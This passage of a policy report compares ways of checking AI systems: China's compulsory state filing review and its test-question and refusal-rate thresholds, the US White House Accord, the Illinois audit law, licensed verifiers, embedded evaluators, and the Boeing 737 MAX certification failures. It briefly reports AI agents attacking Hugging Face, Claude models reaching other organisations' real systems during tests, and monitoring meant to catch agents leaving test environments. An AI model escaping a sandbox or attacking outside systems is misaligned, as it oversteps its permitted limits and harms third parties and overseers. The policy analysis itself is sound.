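Closer supervision can catch a certifier that skips its checks. But to catch a manufacturer that lies, the certifier also needs evidence the manufacturer didn't prepare, for instance from an unannounced visit or a product bought on the open market.

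This would be particularly important for AI in medical devices, because a manufacturer could submit one version of its software for certification and install another in hospitals. A certifier could compare the approved version with a copy taken from a hospital's machine. Some American lawmakers want to license private auditors for frontier models. Those auditors would find that comparison harder, because unreleased models are usually stored only on the developer's servers.

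## China's mandatory state review of AI services

In China, a company has to put a chatbot through a state review before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the review under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Unlike tests by the American or British centres, the review is compulsory, and it comes before release, when the EU's inspection powers are weakest. It also tests for rather different things. A chatbot can fail for insulting an ethnic group or revealing private information, but also for giving answers that harm the country's image.

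### Which services need a filing

The rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Research and internal company tools are normally exempt, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a practice note for companies. A company needs a national filing if it trained the model itself or runs an open-weight model that nobody has filed. A company that only connects its app to a model that already has a filing needs a simpler local registration. Retraining a filed model may require a new filing, but no published rule defines how much retraining makes one necessary.

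Companies apply through the Cyberspace Administration's local offices, which handle registrations themselves and pass filings on to the national office. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and a separate filing for their algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that China had already introduced both duties for recommendation algorithms in 2022.

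Foreign companies have to file too. In July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures do not equal the number of models or companies.

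A company that skips the review may only have to correct the omission. Mondaq describes a case in which local inspectors found an unregistered app built on a filed model, and the company then had to complete the procedure. But a national campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings one of its main targets. In its first phase, regulators took action against over 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. That figure includes products with other violations, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to file.

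### The questions and the pass marks

A company that applies for a filing submits a report on the safety of its service. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first detailed standard for these reports, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the benchmark for the security assessment that the 2023 rules require. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and main pass marks from TC260-003 and adds instructions for checking each requirement.

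The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including a minimum number for every risk, and update it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Examples | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
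| Discrimination | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services such as medical information | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the model's answers. Software checks the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

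Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other questions it should answer. The company draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

For example, a model would pass if it gave 60 bad answers to 1,000 questions (94% clean), the software check produced the same score, and the model refused 288 of 300 forbidden questions (96%) and 9 of 300 permitted ones (3%). A more cautious model might give only 20 bad answers (98% clean) and refuse 299 of the forbidden questions, but it would fail if it also refused 30 of the permitted ones (10%).

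A company can't train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". People also check at least 4,000 items from the filtered data, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that portion must pass.

The company writes the test questions itself, so it could raise its score by choosing easy ones. The 90% mark therefore means little unless officials examine the question bank or ask questions of their own. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) also lets the company carry out the whole assessment itself instead of hiring a third party, provided the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance sign the report.

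### How officials test models

Officials do seem to ask the models their own questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported that the regulator had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review of their models. According to *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), the models had to answer questions on sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that officials also examined training data and safety procedures.

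All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report, whose sources were unnamed people involved in the process. The report also predates the 2025 standard, so some details have probably changed.

The 2025 standard is meant as a reference for companies, officials and outside evaluators. Its methods include reading training records and security logs, sampling the training data and interviewing the staff who monitor the service. An official who followed them would see much that a black-box tester can't, but the methods do not include directly examining the model's parameters.

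It is less clear how thoroughly officials do this. The national office completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, a little over two a day, and the size of its staff is not public. In notes to its translation of the 2025 standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questions whether the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

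Local governments also have a reason to help companies pass the review. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's internet office offers companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months. Officials announced this at a press conference on making Beijing a model city for the digital economy, and Beijing had more filed models than anywhere else in China. An office that takes pride in the number of filings has less reason to refuse one, though its guidance may well lead companies to fix real problems.

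### What the standard counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the list of risks covers harm to the state as well as to individuals. The first group includes promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many governments restrict. It also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and spreading "false and harmful information", a phrase officials could apply to a lot of criticism.

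The minimum numbers of questions give these political risks more weight than privacy or copyright. Companies also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and testing, with at least 200 for each risk in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no keyword minimum.

The pass mark reinforces this because it applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 100 on commercial violations. About 50 of them would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that failed all 50 could still score 95% and pass. But at least 400 of the 2,000 questions must come from the political group, so a model that failed them all would score no more than about 80%.

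The questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't rely on making its model avoid politics. If the model refuses too many of them, it fails the refusal test, and if it answers in the wrong way, it may fail the content test. The safest course is to train the model to give acceptable answers.

The same idea of safety applies after release. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an emergency guide that TC260 issued in September 2025. The guide treats serious breaches of socialist values as comparable to large data leaks. A company has to report these breaches immediately if, for instance, five occur within 24 hours or they affect more than 10,000 users.

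Researchers from Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities helped draft the 2025 standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The drafters argue in their introduction that a minimum standard is urgent because generative AI, though useful, has created many new risks. They aim it mainly at services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. If one accepts that social stability is part of safety, it makes sense to check such a service before it reaches millions of users. Mondaq gives a more practical reason for registering apps as well as models: regulators need to know who is offering a model to the public.

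Someone who rejects the review's political aims could still accept its tests for discrimination, privacy and excessive refusal, which would be useful even in a country without censorship. But a company receives a single filing that covers everything, so users can't tell from it whether the model protects their privacy well or merely avoids offending the government.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek also took part in the drafting. They know what is technically feasible, but they helped write a test that they and their competitors have to pass. They can also afford to maintain thousands of questions and keywords more easily than a small company can, which is the sort of advantage Peltzman saw in American drug regulation.

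### Malware, weapons and loss of control

TC260-003 also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But none of its 31 listed risks names these more severe dangers. A company could include a question about a pathogen under terrorism or national security, but it could also pass without one.

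The 2025 standard omits the passage. It adds checks for hidden backdoors in a model and requires companies to watch for attacks on it. These steps protect the model from hackers but do not measure how well it could hack someone else. A tester would need something like the British institute's simulated networks to measure that.

In August 2025, China's industry ministry and other departments published a separate set of draft ethics rules that, unlike the filing rules, would apply to research and development. After an initial ethics review, researchers working on certain listed systems would need a second review by outside experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems and systems for steering public opinion.

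That difference could matter because the most dangerous model may be one the public can't use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation, and China's filing rules generally don't cover such work. A Chinese developer's public chatbot could pass every content test while a far more capable model in its laboratory needed no filing.

### Who checks the Cyberspace Administration

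The Chinese system has strengths as a safety check. It covers large and small companies, domestic and foreign, and regulators can act against a service that ignores them. Companies also know the main pass marks in advance, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had no such published standard when the US government restricted their models in June 2026.

The review is much weaker on independence. China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, describes the Cyberspace Administration as the national internet control body and says it supervises models such as DeepSeek as part of its work on "information security". The agency that decides whether a chatbot is safe is therefore also responsible for controlling what people read online. If it is too strict about politics or too lax about privacy, no independent body has the job of correcting it.

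Outsiders have little evidence for judging the review. The regulator's notice gives the number of services that completed a filing, but no test scores or number of refusals. The review is close to a formality if 1,245 services passed out of 1,300 that applied, but a serious barrier if 5,000 applied. The standards can also be hard to obtain. CSET translated a draft of the rules on the safety of training data, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China had issued the final rules in April 2025, but CSET had not found their full text in public when it translated the draft.

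Foreigners can check some of the review's results themselves. The US State and Commerce Departments have put standard questions in Chinese and English to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to see how closely the answers follow Beijing's positions, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). American officials have interests of their own, as the dispute over their DeepSeek evaluations showed. Such tests can also reveal political bias much more easily than weaknesses in how the regulator examines training data.

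A company that disagrees with the regulator has few good options. Chinese law allows challenges to administrative decisions in general, but neither the standard nor the regulator's notice describes how to appeal a refused filing. The company will need the same regulator's cooperation for its next product, so it has a strong reason to change the model quietly instead of complaining.

China's state planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on a broader AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The law could require the regulator to publish the number of refusals, with broad reasons, and give companies a clear way to appeal. Neither change would loosen the political rules, so officials might accept them more readily than an independent reviewer.

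## Private auditors under public rules in the United States

The United States has left much of the checking of frontier models to private auditors hired by the AI companies, whereas in China a government agency decides whether a chatbot may go on sale. In the White House Accord, a one-page document from September 2026, six companies promised to use such auditors. An Illinois law from July 2026 requires audits starting in 2028.

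### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the federal testing centre examine its models, but it has not accepted the accord's private check.

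Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
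3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The words "as intended" make the outside auditor's job narrower than it sounds, because the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of all attempts by AI agents to leave a test environment, and the monitoring does catch half, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, likewise complains in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

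The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This could eventually give auditors firmer criteria, but the companies would be writing the standards for their own audits. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

The National Law Review lists further omissions. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, and no federal agency supervises the arrangement. Nobody has to publish the results, so an auditor could report a serious problem to the board committee without the public hearing about it. The accord also doesn't specify what the committee must do about such a problem, for instance whether it must delay a release.

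Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Fear of embarrassment might still lead a company to keep its promise, but that fear is weaker if audits stay secret, since outsiders would struggle to tell a thorough audit from a token one.

The National Law Review also finds some merit in the design. Banks and other regulated businesses already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. A rule that requires a company to have effective controls may also last longer than one that prescribes how to build a model, because the technology changes quickly. This argument for the four layers is reasonable, but it depends on someone outside the company deciding what counts as effective.

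Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Illinois had already enacted some of them.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, and says it borrows heavily from earlier laws in California and New York.

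The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as its first chamber approved it, defines its proposed audits much more closely than the accord defines its own.

| | White House Accord | Illinois act (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no penalties | Compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
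| Who needs an audit | The companies that signed | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| When audits begin | No date given | 1 January 2028, then every year |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, which also pays |
| What the auditor may see | Not specified | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| Who sees the report | The board committee | The company, and in redacted form the state and the public |
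| How an auditor can lose its standing | No procedure | No procedure |

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid an audit by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But a new company with little revenue wouldn't need an audit, however capable its model was.

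The act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

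### What an Illinois auditor would check

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has done this. The act lists topics the framework must cover, such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company, but lets the developer choose its own thresholds for danger.

For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 60% of a set of hacking challenges. If a new model completes 70% and the developer does not strengthen its safeguards, the auditor should report a violation. If the developer had set the threshold at 90%, it would be in compliance without stronger safeguards. The auditor may recommend ways to improve compliance, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

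Publication offers some protection against this. Outsiders can compare companies' thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company that raised its threshold to 90% just before a release would have to explain why.

Developers also have a reason to make vague promises, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. An auditor can easily tell whether a company kept a promise to test every model for at least 20 days, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. The state could reduce this problem by specifying a few tests that every framework must include.

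The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The audit must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. These can guide how an auditor gathers evidence and documents conclusions, but there are still no accepted criteria for what a safe frontier AI company should do.

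### Money, access and publication

The Illinois act deals with the most obvious conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor can't hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

But the act does not require a company to change auditors after a certain number of years or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The hope of being hired again could therefore still influence an auditor's report.

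The access rules are fairly strong for documents. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, along with other necessary materials. The act is less clear about whether "materials" includes the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check the developer's test results, but the developer could reply that its records are enough. The act also doesn't expressly let the auditor interview staff.

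The developer may also impose security rules, such as making auditors work on its premises and restricting the notes they take. Auditors lose little by working in a secure room. Restrictions on notes are more worrying, because an auditor who can't keep a record of the evidence will struggle to defend an unwelcome conclusion, and nobody can later check how carefully the auditor worked.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. The officials who enforce the law may therefore have to trust the developer's claim that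 a missing passage is a trade secret. Letting them read the full report in a secure room would solve this without publishing any secrets.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which are small for companies of this size. The $3 million maximum for a repeated violation is 0.6% of the revenue of a company just large enough to be covered by the act. For a company with revenue of $20 billion it is 0.015%, while the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3%. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine. The fines also apply only to developers, so an auditor who signed a careless report would face no penalty under the act.

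The state gets some evidence without going through the auditor. Employees who manage the most serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the act forbids retaliation against them. An employee could, for example, reveal a training run that the company had hidden from its auditor. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, though these summaries come from the company being checked.

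Illinois would let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule were at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits. The accord almost certainly would not qualify, because it requires nothing and doesn't define independence. The companies that signed it will still have to meet the Illinois requirements if they are large enough.

### Licensed verifiers

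Neither the accord nor the Illinois act provides a way to disqualify a bad auditor. California lawmakers have considered two bills that would. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed the public to report misconduct. The state can learn from enrolment who is working as an auditor, but not whether they are competent.

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw that approval if they did the job badly. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that had a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would put the federal testing centre in charge of licensing auditors.

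These proposals draw on the idea of a licensed verifier, a private auditor that may work only with a government licence. A full system would work like this:

1. The government sets a goal, for example that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. Private organisations propose methods for checking whether a model meets the goal. The government licenses those whose methods and independence it finds convincing.
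3. A developer chooses one of the licensed verifiers and pays it.
4. The verifier examines the model, issues a certificate if it passes, and keeps checking after release.
5. The government reviews the verifiers' work and withdraws the licences of those that perform badly.

Fathom, a non-profit that supports this approach, argues that legislators can't keep up with AI but can set goals and leave the methods to specialists. It also argues that verifiers would compete to develop better and cheaper tests. This is plausible for some improvements. A verifier that could test an AI model in two weeks instead of six, and find just as many problems, would win a lot of business.

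### Whether competition makes verifiers stricter or more lenient

Developers would also value a verifier that found fewer problems. Whether they would choose one depends on what an undetected flaw would cost them.

Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw. A strict verifier finds the flaw 90% of the time, and a lenient one 50%. If a verifier finds a flaw, the developer has to delay the release to fix it, at a cost of $100 million. Both verifiers charge the same fee.

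The strict verifier will find a flaw in 18% of all models and miss a flaw in 2%, while the lenient verifier will find a flaw in 10% and miss a flaw in 10%. Choosing the strict verifier therefore raises the chance of a delay by 8 percentage points and lowers the chance of releasing a flawed model by the same amount. The developer gains from this only if releasing a flawed model would cost it more than the $100 million delay.

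Now suppose a flaw would cost the developer $300 million, of which $250 million is compensation to victims. The developer should prefer the strict verifier. But if a certificate protects it from paying the compensation, the flaw costs it only $50 million, and the lenient verifier becomes its better choice, even though the victims lose just as much.

The legal protection that attracts developers to a voluntary scheme can also encourage them to look for an easy certificate. Lawmakers could, for instance, withdraw the protection when a developer hid evidence or the verifier failed to follow its own methods. Reputation would also restrain some developers, since customers may leave after a disaster even if no court awards damages.

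The government could counter the pull towards leniency by measuring how good the verifiers are, but waiting for real disasters would take too long. If the verifiers together examined five models a year and one in five had a serious flaw, they would face about one flaw a year. Collecting ten cases would take around a decade, and the flaws that the verifiers missed might go undiscovered.

A quicker method would be to give every verifier the same ten models, in which researchers had planted flaws. If passing required finding the flaws in at least eight models, the strict verifier in the example would pass about 93% of the time and the lenient one about 5% of the time. The planted flaws might not resemble those that arise naturally, and a verifier would probably work harder if it knew it was being tested. But even an imperfect test would give developers and the public a reason to prefer verifiers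 that find flaws.

Withdrawing a verifier's licence would be harder than awarding one. If only three firms could examine frontier models and one of them checked half the industry, withdrawing its licence would leave several developers without a verifier. The government might then tolerate poor work to avoid holding up releases. It would need less drastic powers, such as fining the firm, banning it from taking new clients or ordering another verifier to repeat an examination.

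### Who should pay, and who should do the work

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The funding addresses the problem of payment more directly than a licence does, because an evaluator paid by the clearinghouse has less to fear from angering a developer, particularly if the clearinghouse also decides which evaluator examines which company.

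The Illinois act already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, and a developer can't reduce its payment by complaining that officials are too strict. The state could collect money for audits in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor's next job would no longer depend on the company it had just examined.

A clearinghouse has its own weaknesses. Evaluators would depend on it instead of the developers, so its managers could punish a critical evaluator by withholding work. If the government funded it, an administration could cut its budget after an unwelcome report. It would also need people who knew enough about frontier models to match evaluators with the right tasks. Publishing the reasons for its assignments would make favouritism easier to notice.

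Public and private bodies can also divide the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues draw on nine auditing regimes from various industries. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical examinations of models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle much of the rest, such as checking a company's governance and security or testing a model from the outside.

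This division makes sense where the information is most sensitive. A government tester doesn't sell services to a developer's competitors and can more easily use classified intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers. But the American testing centre has a small budget and has stopped publishing its results. Giving it the most important examinations would help only if Congress also gave it more staff and protected its independence from the White House.

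### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company instead of receiving a model shortly before its release. An evaluator who follows a model's development for months could notice that a worrying test result had disappeared from the final report, while a tester with one week of access would see only the final version. Embedded evaluators could also learn about models the company uses internally and never sells.

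An evaluator who works with a company's developers every day can easily become too close to them and may hesitate to accuse them of carelessness. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works, and developers would worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to other companies.

The value of the promise depends heavily on its terms. An evaluator who needs permission to open each document is little better off than an outside tester. If the company can veto publication, the public will learn about serious problems only when the company wants it to. A good agreement would let the evaluator publish conclusions after removing trade secrets and report urgent dangers directly to a government body. It would also bar the company from ending the agreement because of a finding.

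The Illinois act has a similar gap. Its audit section does not expressly require or entitle the auditor to alert the state, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality. If an auditor discovered an immediate danger in March and the audit report was not due until the summer, the auditor might have to rely on the developer to act.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 illustrates another limit on outside checks. Records of what OpenAI's agents wrote and did can show how the attack unfolded, but not whether something in the agents' training made them inclined to attack. To find that out, investigators would need the access to models and training data that METR has since requested for future investigations.

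Without that access, an investigator can describe an incident accurately and still be unable to tell whether the developer's remedy will work. For example, a company might block the route its agents used to reach the internet. That would be enough if the agents had stumbled on an open connection, but much less reassuring if training had taught them to get around any obstacle to a high score.

### When a safety test causes the harm

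Outside testers can also create danger. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions incidents during tests that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed by the time of the accord. Kumari reports that Anthropic found several cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems. Some of the tests that reached real companies in 2026 involved Irregular, a private firm that evaluates AI models.

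A firm's involvement in a test that went wrong doesn't show that the firm was at fault. At least three things can go wrong, and different people may control each. The tester may leave a simulated network connected to the internet by mistake. The developer may supply a model with its safeguards switched off and fail to warn the tester how persistently it pursues a goal. Or each may assume the other is watching the agents while they work. The British institute's incident in July combined several of these failures, even though a single organisation was running the test.

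American rules barely address safety during outside testing. The accord's controls apply during "training and deployment", and the text doesn't mention outside testing separately. The Illinois act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer can hand a model to a testing firm before publishing the transparency report required on release. That order makes sense because the report is supposed to describe the testers' findings, but the act puts no safety duties on the testing firm in the meantime.

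The act's reporting rules would probably miss many of these incidents too. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into another company's network during a test and stole passwords but injured nobody would often fall outside these categories.

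Until the law covers such cases, the contract between the developer and the tester has to. It should name the person who watches the agents in real time and has authority to stop them. It should specify who checks that the test network is sealed, who tells the victims if something escapes, and who pays for the damage. The developer usually knows the most about the model, and the tester knows the most about the network it built, so each would have to give the other information it might prefer to keep private.

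## Aviation: delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators relied on company employees and private specialists long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer's own staff approve much of its work on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA used this system of delegated certification. But Boeing's staff also approved much of the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

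### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft design and a separate airworthiness certificate to confirm that each newly built aircraft is safe to operate. Federal law lets the agency delegate work on both to qualified people outside government.

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The agency delegates because it has limited staff and because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too.

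The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorizes companies, and experienced ones appoint and manage their own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

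The representatives have some protection. FAA rules require the company to keep its other business from interfering with their work, and Boeing's unit is officially an independent group within the company. A 2015 settlement over earlier violations barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for Boeing. But Boeing still paid and supervised the representatives, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's technical experts.

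### What Boeing changed, and what it told the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

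Boeing had a financial reason to play down the new software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the representatives knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that anybody told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents that recorded the result.

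In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives approved the plan.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only at high speed and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, managers approved a version that also worked at low speed, because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. The new version could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far, and could activate repeatedly. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, and the chief project engineer later said he had approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

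Hours after that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Some of Boeing's representatives had seen the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Boeing colleagues discounted these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

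Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It says its employees repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and described it as new, and that FAA staff observed the expanded version during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign regulators, accepted that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do.

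### What the FAA had handed over

The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. Its parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT), has an inspector general who audits the FAA. The House committee cites a timeline by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), according to which the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (about a third) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (nearly nine-tenths) by November 2016.

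Two of the documents on MCAS were safety assessments that the FAA had originally decided to approve itself. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots tried to counteract it until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's flight the day before, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had realised what was happening and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer, but nobody recorded this in the maintenance log.

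On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. In some ways this is more worrying than a broken rule, because stricter compliance with the same process might not have prevented the crashes.

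Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But Senate Commerce Committee staff, working for a Republican chairman, were also highly critical, concluding that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the aircraft was being recertified and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. An auditor in the same department as the agency it audits can therefore still need that agency's cooperation, much as an AI auditor needs a developer's.

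### The evidence of pressure

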